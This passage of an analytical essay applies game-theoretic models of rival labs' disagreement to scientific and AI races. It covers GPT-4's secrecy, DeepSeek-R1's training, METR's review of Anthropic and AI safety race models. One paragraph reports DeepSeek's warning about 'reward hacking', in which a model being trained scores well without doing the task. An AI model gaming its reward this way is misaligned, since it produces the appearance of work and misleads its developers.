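Suppose both labs think A has a 0.6 probability of being the right approach. If both work on A and A is right, at least one succeeds with probability 0.75, so the overall chance of discovery is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If they split up, one of them is certain to be on the right approach, so the chance of discovery is 0.5. But both labs choose A, because a lab that joins its rival on A expects to win 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225, while a lab alone on B expects only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

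A third of the 0.225 is taken from the rival, which would have expected 0.3 if it were working on A alone. Joining the rival on A therefore adds only 0.15 to the chance of discovery, compared with 0.2 for working on B.

If A is right with probability π, a lab joins its rival on A when 0.375π is more than 0.5(1 − π), which happens when π is above 0.571. Crowding into A makes discovery more likely than splitting up only if 0.75π is more than 0.5, which requires π above 0.667. Between the two cut-offs, labs that agree crowd into A even though discovery would be more likely if they split up.

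Two labs that give A a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of working will choose different approaches however others read the evidence, so their chance of discovery is always 0.5. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.6 would consider this 0.05 better than the chance for two labs that share the forecaster's view. A forecaster at 0.9 would expect two like-minded labs to succeed with probability 0.675 and would regard the disagreement as a serious mistake. In this example, disagreement can never raise the chance of discovery by more than about 0.07, but it can lower it by as much as 0.25 if A is certain to work.

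A fairly small disagreement is enough to separate the labs. If one gives A a probability of 0.65 and the other 0.55, both favour A, but the less confident one would rather have B to itself than share A. If the probabilities were 0.62 and 0.58, both labs would still pursue A.

Disagreement can also help below the lower cut-off, where labs that agree are willing to try different approaches but have to settle who takes which. If π is 0.5 and each lab tosses a coin, they pick the same approach half the time and the chance of discovery drops to about 0.44. Matros and Smirnov (2016) study a harsher version, in which two rivals search an island for treasure. If the rivals cannot avoid searching the same places, the race uses up everything they could have gained from the prize. If they can coordinate even a little and the island is small enough, they search all of it and both profit. Known disagreement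 could replace an agreement about who searches where.

How much disagreement helps depends on p, a lab's chance of success when it has picked the right approach. Labs that agree both choose the same approach once π passes 2/(4 − p), but this is best for discovery only when π is above 1/(2 − p). Disagreement helps between these two values. With p = 0.9, that range runs from 0.65 to 0.91, because a second lab on the right approach adds almost nothing. With p = 0.1, it runs only from 0.513 to 0.526, because two labs on the right approach seldom both succeed, so there is little reason to send one of them elsewhere.

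### If the labs can try again

Crowding is less harmful in a race with a second period. If both labs give A a probability of 0.6, they both start on A. If both fail, they lower that probability to 0.27 and move to B together. By the end, each approach has had two attempts, and the chance of discovery is 0.75. Labs that give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 work on different approaches and stay with them for both periods. Each approach again gets two attempts, so the chance of discovery is also 0.75. In this case, disagreement makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't change the overall chance of discovery.

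*Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) analyses a longer race in which two firms choose between two projects in every period and can see each other's past choices. If the projects differ only in how likely each is to be the right one, competition leads to an efficient search. If they also differ in other ways, such as cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little. In the efficient case, the firms need not disagree, as long as each can respond to what the other has already tried.

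### Variety without disagreement

In most of the economic literature on the direction of research, prizes and costs explain why researchers work on different things. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models researchers who know the value of each open problem and share the expected reward with everyone else working on it. They spread out because each researcher's expected reward falls as a problem gets more crowded. They still don't spread out enough, since a newcomer to a "hot" problem ignores the loss to those already there. In the smallest case, with two researchers and two problems, the paper's conditions give the cut-offs of 0.571 and 0.667 if we replace the values of the problems with the probabilities of the two approaches. In one rough calculation with many researchers, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one.

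A second period strengthens the case for spreading out in this model, because the problems are separate and a good one left unsolved in the first period can still be solved in the second. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example in which the problems are worth 3 and 1, one researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Over a single period, working together on the better problem and splitting up are both worth 1.5. Over two periods, starting on different problems is worth about 2.55 and starting together on the better one is worth 2.50, yet both researchers choose the better problem. In the invented example, the approaches are alternative ways to reach a single solution, so once one succeeds, there is no second prize left to pursue.

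Costs can also lead competitors to choose similar projects. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Dasgupta and Maskin assume that unusual projects are more expensive, and find that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. In *The direction of innovation* (2017), Bryan and Lemus find that firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries. A lab with an unusual opinion would counteract both tendencies, though not always usefully.

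Market structure also affects how many approaches firms try. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds that tougher competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, consider two firms that know exactly one of many possible projects will work but have no idea which. If the firms pool their research, they can drop duplicate projects and either spend the money on untried ones or keep it. When competition in the product market is fairly intense, they widen the search only if borrowing is expensive enough. A joint venture is therefore another way for rivals to cover more approaches, and it doesn't require anyone to hold a mistaken belief.

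Firms that share a belief can also differ in ability. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between an established method and an innovative one that may not work. Equally able firms abandon the innovative method at the right time. If one firm is better at using it, the weaker firm keeps using it longer than the two would choose jointly. Das and Klein also describe a 2018 model by Wong in which firms start with different probabilities of success. Unlike in Bonomi's model, these differences need not reflect disagreement, because each firm's technology is good or bad independently of the other's.

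### How prize-seekers divide the work

Philosophers of science have asked the same question about whole communities of researchers. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays offer each chemist a better chance, so those who care only about using the better method all choose X-rays. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it.

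Chemists who want a prize behave differently. If everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, a less promising method becomes attractive once the better one is crowded. When both methods respond quickly to extra work, the number of chemists on the better one settles near

n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

where N is the number of chemists and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort. Take 30 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, and suppose that each additional chemist realises about 40% of whatever potential a method has left. The prize-seekers divide 20 to 10 and find the structure with probability 0.898. The best division, 16 to 14, would raise this only to 0.900, whereas 30 chemists on X-rays would succeed with probability 0.6.

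These chemists all hold the same beliefs, and ambition alone leads them to choose different approaches. The two labs at 0.6 also wanted to win a prize but chose the same approach, partly because there were only two of them. With more labs, the share of the prize available on A would shrink until one of them preferred B. Disagreement can therefore help more in a race between a handful of labs than in a field with hundreds of competitors.

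Kitcher shows that a large community can get stuck on a popular method when the alternative needs a critical mass of workers before it has much chance of success, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. A laboratory director who can move an entire team may break the deadlock.

### When persuasion ends the variety

Kitcher also describes chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's chemistry. One experiment lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49, and every rational chemist changes sides. Each has responded correctly, but the community has abandoned a theory that is almost as likely to be true as its rival. Kitcher thinks such a community would be better off with a few stubborn members.

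Successful persuasion also reduces variety in Bonomi's 2024 version, where one breakthrough by Ann can lead both players to work on A for the rest of the game. This does no harm there, but it can be harmful in a race for a single solution.

In the two-lab example, the labs now work on different approaches, and the lab on A gets a promising early result that doesn't yet solve the problem. If such results are 60% accurate, a forecaster and a rival who both began at 0.5 move to 0.6. The rival is now above 0.571, the point at which it switches, so it joins the lab on A, and the chance of discovery falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If such results are 80% accurate, the forecaster and the rival both move to 0.8, and the rival's switch raises the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.6.

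A firm skeptic makes the opposite mistake. A rival who began at 0.1 would move only to 0.31 after the more accurate result and would stay on B, although the forecaster would now want both labs on A. The rival would switch only after a second result of the same quality. Strong disagreement therefore keeps labs on different approaches when the evidence is weak, but also when it is good enough to justify working on the same one.

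Rivalry adds to the delay. A lab that gives approach A a 0.8 chance of working expects to win 0.4 if it is the only lab on A and 0.3 if a rival joins it. It would therefore rather hide the 80% accurate result, even though publishing it could make a discovery more likely.

Zollman's 2010 model shows how the length of a disagreement matters in a larger group. Simulated scientists choose between two methods that succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. They begin with different estimates, use whichever method currently looks better, and revise those estimates using their own results and those of their contacts. If all the scientists see each other's results, an unlucky run can turn the whole group against the better method, and nobody then gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups settle on the better method more often when each scientist sees only two neighbours' results.

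Scientists who always use the method that looks better will all use the same one unless their beliefs differ. Very firm initial beliefs can keep both methods in use. They also reverse the ranking of the groups, so that full communication works best, because it takes a lot of evidence to change anyone's mind. Scientists who are both stubborn and poorly informed do badly because they often fail to agree within the simulation's 10,000 rounds. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for scientists to test both methods and then ends, which Zollman calls transient diversity.

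Disagreement is only one of several things that can delay a consensus. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated features of groups help in this way, including habit, errors in communication and sparse social networks. A less demanding rule for copying others can also delay consensus. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopt a randomly chosen better solution can outperform groups whose members always adopt the best one they know of.

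Research on stomach ulcers is the usual historical example. Scientists gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and returned to it only decades later with the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori*. The standard explanation is that a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria in the human stomach and convinced nearly everyone. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines that explanation through digital textual analysis. If that explanation is right, a few more researchers who distrusted Palmer's result might have saved years of work. But people chose this example in hindsight, and nobody counts the stubborn researchers who kept working on ideas that were wrong.

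### Evidence from programming contests

Real contests offer some evidence on when a wider search is worthwhile. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 contests, covering 645 problems, on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder divided entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed for prizes mainly within their own room. Different rooms worked on the same problems with different numbers of competitors, so Boudreau and colleagues could see how having more rivals affected performance on a given problem.

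Adding competitors lowered scores across the whole range, which is consistent with people trying less hard when they are less likely to win. But the best score fell less than the others, because each additional person was another chance of an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort outweighed this benefit when a problem belonged to a single field with established methods, while more competitors raised the best score when a problem combined several fields and the right approach was less obvious. Extra competitors also discouraged people less when there was more uncertainty.

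These results support the idea that several attempts are most useful when nobody knows which approach will work. They are weaker evidence that disagreement produces those attempts. The programmers could see each other's skill ratings and who had submitted a solution, but the contests didn't record what they believed about each other's methods. The programmers may have tried different approaches simply because they were working separately. A 75-minute contest also leaves little time for one competitor's success to change another's approach.

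Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, similarly finds in simulations that a mixture of ways of learning helps a scientific community only if its problems are difficult enough. But a problem in a race can be difficult in two ways. If researchers can't tell which approach is right, π is close to 0.5 and a second approach is worth trying. If they know which approach is right but it rarely succeeds, p is low, and a lab that pursues another approach out of disagreement is mostly wasting its time.

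## AI labs that bet on different technical approaches

AI labs have pursued different approaches for years, long enough for one lab's success to change what another works on. Testing the theory on them would require knowing what each lab believed beforehand, what result appeared, which labs shifted effort afterwards, and what the successful lab revealed. Results and disclosures are on the public record, but beliefs are harder to establish because labs tend to describe them after the event or while raising money.

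### Did ChatGPT convert anyone?

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large language model, which learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text, could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on the later GPT-3.5, and competitors hurried to build their own. This looks like Bonomi's game, with one optimistic lab winning over the skeptics.

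Google's researchers are very unlikely to have thought that the approach behind ChatGPT was a dead end, because they had described two models with similar or better test scores before it came out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. Google's U-PaLM, the best language model from outside OpenAI, scored 70.7%, and Google's Flan-PaLM, which had extra tuning, scored 75.2%.

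ChatGPT mainly showed how much the public wanted such a product. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two main AI groups that April. In the running example, a player who ignores the future and has a prior of 0.6 would raise their effort from 0.15 to 0.225 either if the prior rose to 0.9 or if the value of a breakthrough rose from 1 to 1.5. An outsider who saw only Google's extra effort therefore could not tell whether the company had changed its mind about the technology or about the market.

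Treating a lab as one player with one prior is also risky. OpenAI's comparison includes LLaMA, a language model that Meta built even though Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was already a public critic of the approach.

### Showing that it works without showing how

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the make-up of its training data. In March 2023, it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. It promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

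But OpenAI published a good deal of evidence that the approach worked. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and in a simulated bar exam it placed in the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had placed in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted the formula

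L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of compute, c is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.1, for example, ten thousand times the compute would cut the removable part by 60%. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results from it.

This evidence might persuade a skeptic who expected larger models to stop improving, so a lab that wanted its rivals to stay skeptical would have kept it secret. OpenAI disclosed it but withheld the details that would help a lab already convinced of the approach.

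A lab can have good reason to hide the details of its method even when its rivals already believe in the approach. Suppose a rival who believes in it will work at 0.25 in the second period. If publishing the method cuts the rival's cost parameter c from 4 to 3, the rival will work at 0.333 instead. With a stake of −0.5, this lowers the publisher's payoff by about 0.042. That loss doesn't depend on any change in the rival's beliefs, so secrecy about methods is poor evidence that a lab wants its rivals to remain skeptical.

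The secrecy left outsiders guessing about GPT-4's design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to infer it from scaling laws. A conventional model of the size it considered would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper therefore guessed that GPT-4 was closer to a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Its readers would have known that GPT-4 worked but not much about how to build a similar model.

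### Reasoning models, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI repeated this pattern in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and showed that more training and longer reasoning both improved the results. It did not publish the full method, and it gave users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

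Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the method in detail. For each question, the model being trained writes 16 answers, and simple rules check whether each is correct and in the right format. The training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

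If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. This training raised the score of R1-Zero, a first version of the model, on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no human examples of reasoning used in this stage.

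DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO, the training method they used for R1, early in 2024, months before o1 appeared. They were therefore not skeptics whom o1 converted, though OpenAI's success may have persuaded them to use the method more, or sooner. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek does disagree with the usual practice of training on human demonstrations. It says it skipped that step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold a model back. DeepSeek reported this hypothesis in the same paper as the successful result, so it is weak evidence of how confident anyone was beforehand. DeepSeek also partly returned to the usual practice. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the final R1 model was also trained on several thousand human-style examples.

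Other groups responded quickly to DeepSeek's release of R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) already cites public projects on reinforcement learning for reasoning from a Hong Kong university group and from Hugging Face, whose project is called Open R1. These groups were mostly building on open research, so their interest doesn't show how the release affected DeepSeek's closest rivals. Investors reacted too, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly 17% of its market value in one day.

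### Why would DeepSeek publish?

DeepSeek released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. It also warned that learned reward models, which use another neural network to judge answers, are prone to "reward hacking", in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. DeepSeek therefore did not use them for reasoning tasks, and it found similar trouble when it trained for too long on learned judgements of human preferences. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm hides dead ends like this and lets its rival waste time on them. The warning is therefore better evidence than the release of the weights that DeepSeek was not trying to keep others uninformed.

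DeepSeek's decision to publish does not show that it wanted to persuade its rivals that the approach worked. They had already seen o1 by January 2025, so they could learn little about that from the publication. If a skeptic had an 80% chance of coming round without the optimist's help, an optimist with a stake of −0.5 would lose only 0.025 on average from a public breakthrough, instead of 0.125. A lab that comes second therefore has less to lose from changing rivals' beliefs than the lab that came first, but openness still gives away know-how, and DeepSeek gave away a lot of it.

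DeepSeek-AI says in its paper that it hoped the smaller models it released would help researchers understand and build reasoning models. That would make sense for a lab that benefits from other people's work on open models, much as a firm benefits when others adopt its standard. Publicity and recruitment would also explain the release. We can't tell from the paper which of these reasons mattered most.

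### Two dissenters

LeCun and Ilya Sutskever resemble Bonomi's skeptics more than Google or DeepSeek do. Both built their reputations on the neural networks that language models use but now work on other approaches.

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and now runs AMI Labs, which develops "world models" meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reports that May 2026 preprints from researchers close to LeCun supported the training target of JEPA, his preferred design, but found that current models were still brittle. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes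 other computer scientists who are also turning to world models because they see too many limits in language models.

Sutskever is a milder skeptic. He co-founded OpenAI and served as its chief scientist, then left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Ilya新模型要来了？* that he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said in November 2025 that research was coming back. He thinks more data and compute will still improve current models but won't bring another leap like the last one, because the models generalise much worse than people do. He is still open to scaling. When Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, he said the company now had research worth scaling, as 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

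Sutskever's disagreement with his former colleagues is hard to attribute entirely to private information, because he had worked on the GPT models and knew much of what they knew when he left. SSI and his former colleagues have since each gathered evidence that the other hasn't seen, so it has become harder to separate private information from other causes of the disagreement.

Language models have had many visible successes since LeCun and Sutskever made their choices. In Bonomi's 2024 version, a single breakthrough would have converted the skeptic, but these successes have not converted LeCun. Stubbornness is one possible reason. Another is that Bonomi's players agree on what counts as a breakthrough, while LeCun and proponents of language models may not. LeCun grants that language models can pass exams, so another passed exam is consistent with his view. He would find it much harder to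 explain a robot that learned a new household as quickly as a child, using a language model and little else.

Neither company had produced a comparable success that could persuade the other side. SSI had published no research by late August 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. A partner at one of SSI's investors said he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year, but the model's link to SSI was a rumour.

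### What Anthropic let its evaluators publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave METR unusual access to data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, interviewed staff and saw figures on training runs, the compute used for each kind of training, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

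Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A lab with a negative stake would behave this way. But METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that using AI to do AI research was already working, which was the conclusion most likely to persuade a doubtful rival. Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2023, protected the details more carefully than the news that the approach worked. It may have had little choice, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and suppressing all of METR's conclusions would have attracted attention.

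Anthropic had been a little more guarded about its own progress, telling the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic may have chosen the public wording to keep rivals doubtful, or out of ordinary caution about an uncertain number.

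Anthropic had made a similar choice about its model Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company attributing the model's jump in ability to human research and declining to describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive". Outside reviewers learned more about the advance than the company made public.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's verdict led many people to expect faster progress, although they could not see most of the evidence. They evidently thought METR knew something they didn't, so their earlier disagreement came at least partly from having different information. A reputable evaluator can therefore spread a lab's conclusion without spreading its methods. No rival lab has said that it changed its plans in response.

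### Rivals are not the only audience

Labs need money, staff and customers, and what they show to these people usually reaches their rivals as well. If a public breakthrough also brings the optimist investors worth 0.2, the earlier condition for first-period effort with a stake of −0.5 becomes

4e = 1 + 0.2 − 0.125

so effort is about 0.269, more than the 0.25 of a player who ignores the future. An observer who left the investors out would conclude that this lab wanted converts. In fact it would prefer to show the breakthrough to investors alone, in which case it would choose 0.3.

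SSI has come close to doing this. The Chinese outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* that Nvidia said it agreed to invest after close access to SSI's confidential research. News reports put the investment at $5 billion, on top of about $7 billion that SSI had already raised, although the company had no revenue. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Rivals saw almost nothing of the research. For a long time, SSI's website offered little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants.

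Of these cases, SSI's behaviour therefore best fits a lab that wants its rivals to remain unconvinced, but it also fits a lab with nothing impressive to show. SSI said from the start that it would not release intermediate products, so rivals can infer little from its silence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that SSI has an important result, and a 90% chance that SSI would keep quiet about such a result. SSI's silence then lowers the rival's estimate only to 28%. If the rival instead expected SSI to publish half of its important results, silence would lower the estimate to 18%.

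Private demonstrations also reveal a little to rivals. If Nvidia would invest 80% of the time after seeing an important result and 40% of the time without one, news of its investment raises a rival's estimate of the probability that the lab has such a result from 0.28 to 0.44. Nvidia might invest even if it doubted the research, because it sells chips to labs with many different views and SSI had mostly been using Google's. An investor who gives an approach one chance in ten can still sensibly back it if success would pay more than ten times the stake. The billions invested in SSI and AMI Labs show that some investors think another approach might surpass language models, which is a much weaker view than the founders hold.

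LeCun tells conference audiences and reporters that his competitors are on the wrong track, which at first seems the opposite of what Sutskever does. He was still arguing with them in October, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). This is odd if he gains from their mistake, but his rivals have known his opinion for years, and under open disagreement repeating it won't change their plans. The same speech may well impress an engineer choosing an employer. His company, AMI Labs, has been less open about its technical work, if ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, is right to include it among the secretive firms. Arguing in public while keeping the research secret makes sense if the argument is meant for recruits and investors.

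The bar exam score OpenAI published also makes more sense as a message to customers than to rivals. A rival's engineers would have learned more from the scaling curve, and even more from the details OpenAI left out.

### Cheap capital and other reasons to work hard

High effort is even weaker evidence of what a lab wants from its rivals than disclosure is. In the running example, a fall of about 15% in the cost of effort, from c = 4 to c = 3.41, would raise the effort of an optimist with a stake of −0.5 from 0.219 back to 0.25, completely hiding the persuasion motive.

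Labs' resources have changed by far more than 15%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Todd points out that more revenue pays for more compute. Investors willing to put billions into a company without a product have much the same effect on cost. AI tools that do part of the research also raise a lab's output without changing its motives, and METR thinks they probably account for most of Anthropic's speed-up. A change of a few percent in response to a rival's opinion would be too small to detect among these larger changes.

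The cases therefore cannot be used to test Bonomi's central prediction, that an optimist's effort depends on how skeptical the other player is. A test would need to compare labs that face convinced rivals with similar labs that face unconvinced ones. Krieger could make a similar comparison for drug companies because he had thousands of projects, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, and they all saw ChatGPT at the same time.

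No one can observe how much the industry would have achieved if its members had agreed, so the claim that disagreeing pairs produce more remains untested here. The milder skeptic's response is equally hard to check. A skeptic with a negative stake should work slightly harder on an approach in the hope of disappointing the optimist, but LeCun and Sutskever left the labs that were scaling language models and put their effort elsewhere.

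Better evidence would be a lab's internal forecasts and its division of compute between approaches, recorded before and after a rival's success. These would show whether the success changed the lab's beliefs, its budget or both. METR has seen some records of this kind at Anthropic, but had to leave most of the important ones out of its public report.

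## Disagreement over the danger of an approach in an AI race

Two labs can agree that an approach works but disagree about whether it is safe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the heads of several other American AI companies soon backed him. LeCun, by contrast, has said he has "zero concerns" about human extinction.

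A lab can leave a rival alone if it thinks the rival is only wasting money, but it has more reason to argue if it thinks the rival is about to cause a disaster that would hit them both. That is why Ann, in the earlier example of a shared disaster, wanted to change Bob's mind even though he was her competitor.

### What the race models assume about danger

Much of the later work on AI races builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the team's own level of safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the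 teams.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − 0.3, where s is the leader's. It prefers this to losing when s − 0.3 > (1 − e)s, or equivalently when s > 0.3/e. With e = 0.5, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With e = 1, the maximum is 0.3, and the chance rises to 70%.

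Both teams in the paper's model take the risk to be 1 − s. Suppose instead, in a variation that is not in the paper, that the follower alone thinks the risk is half that. With e = 0.5, the follower would undercut the leader at any safety level above 0.3, so the leader would have to lower its own from 0.6 to 0.3, although its view of the danger hasn't changed.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities, rather than about the technology's danger, affects investment in safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explicitly states the usual assumption that the players agree about the danger. Both countries in its model have the same information, and therefore the same view of the benefits of coming first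 and the risks of rushing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on perceptions. In its model, two states each either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the perceived harm from losing control is high enough compared with the value of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. But the model assumes that both states perceive the same harm. In one outcome, the state in front pauses while the one behind races, because they differ in capability. Even with equal capabilities, one state could pause while the other races if only one thought the harm would be high.

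*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, so racing is poor evidence that a firm thinks the danger is small.

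### An optimist sets the pace

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms will take a dangerous technology before they stop. Both advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is advancing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at a rate λ, which both firms know. A firm that is level with its rival or behind it adds nothing to this risk, which disappears once both have stopped.

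A firm whose rival has stopped continues developing as long as this raises its future profit at a higher percentage rate than λ, the rate at which development exposes all of that profit to the disaster. If two firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal for firms that are level, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

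In the next example, which is not in the paper, the firms have different beliefs. Suppose a firm that has spent t years on the approach earns 1 + t a year, whatever its rival does. Its profit grows at the rate 1/(1 + t), which falls to 0.2 at t = 4 and to 0.1 at t = 9. If both firms think the hazard is 0.2 a year, both stop after 4 years. If one firm, the optimist, thinks the hazard is 0.1 a year, it stops after 9.

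The skeptic still thinks the hazard is 0.2, but follows the optimist to 9. If it stopped alone, it would give up profit without reducing the risk, because the optimist would keep advancing the technology. Since both firms race equally hard, an outsider couldn't tell which one was worried about the danger.

With a discount rate of 10%, stopping together at t = 4 is worth 50 to either firm. The optimist thinks racing on to t = 9 is worth about 59. The skeptic, who sees only a 37% chance of getting there without a disaster, thinks it is worth about 40. By converting the optimist at t = 4, the skeptic would gain about 10, or two years' profit. The optimist would gain nothing by converting the skeptic, who will race to t = 9 in any case. Only the skeptic has a motive to persuade, unlike in Bonomi's team, where the optimist had the stronger motive.

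The optimist stops sooner if a rival's progress cuts its profit, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Suppose each year of the rival's progress lowers the optimist's profit by 2.5%. The optimist knows that the skeptic will stop as soon as it does, which would also end this loss, so it continues only while 1/(1 + t) is above 0.125 and stops at t = 7. If the skeptic came to share the optimist's view, it would no longer stop when the optimist did, and both would continue to t = 9, so the optimist has a reason to keep the skeptic worried.

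The skeptic follows only because a second firm adds no risk. If a second firm did add risk, the skeptic would have a reason to stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that stopping alone could backfire, because the remaining firm would face a lower hazard and might race for longer.

The model comes closest to differing beliefs when each firm can doubt whether its rival is rational, where an irrational firm never stops. In one numerical case, the hazard is so high that a disaster takes a year on average. The race is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm if both stop now, 1.18 years if neither ever stops, and 0.74 years to a firm that stops while its rival races on. A firm that is sure its rival will never stop therefore races too, although a joint stop would be worth more than eight times as much.

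In this case, if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, a firm gains by stopping first when it thinks its rival has more than about a 5% chance of following. If the news takes two years on average to arrive, the threshold rises to 17%. But a rational firm that put the hazard at 0.2 would also never stop, because by its estimate an endless race is worth 20. Under open disagreement, the skeptic knows that it faces such a firm, so it can't expect a joint stop unless it can change the other firm's mind.

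### Evidence that comes too late

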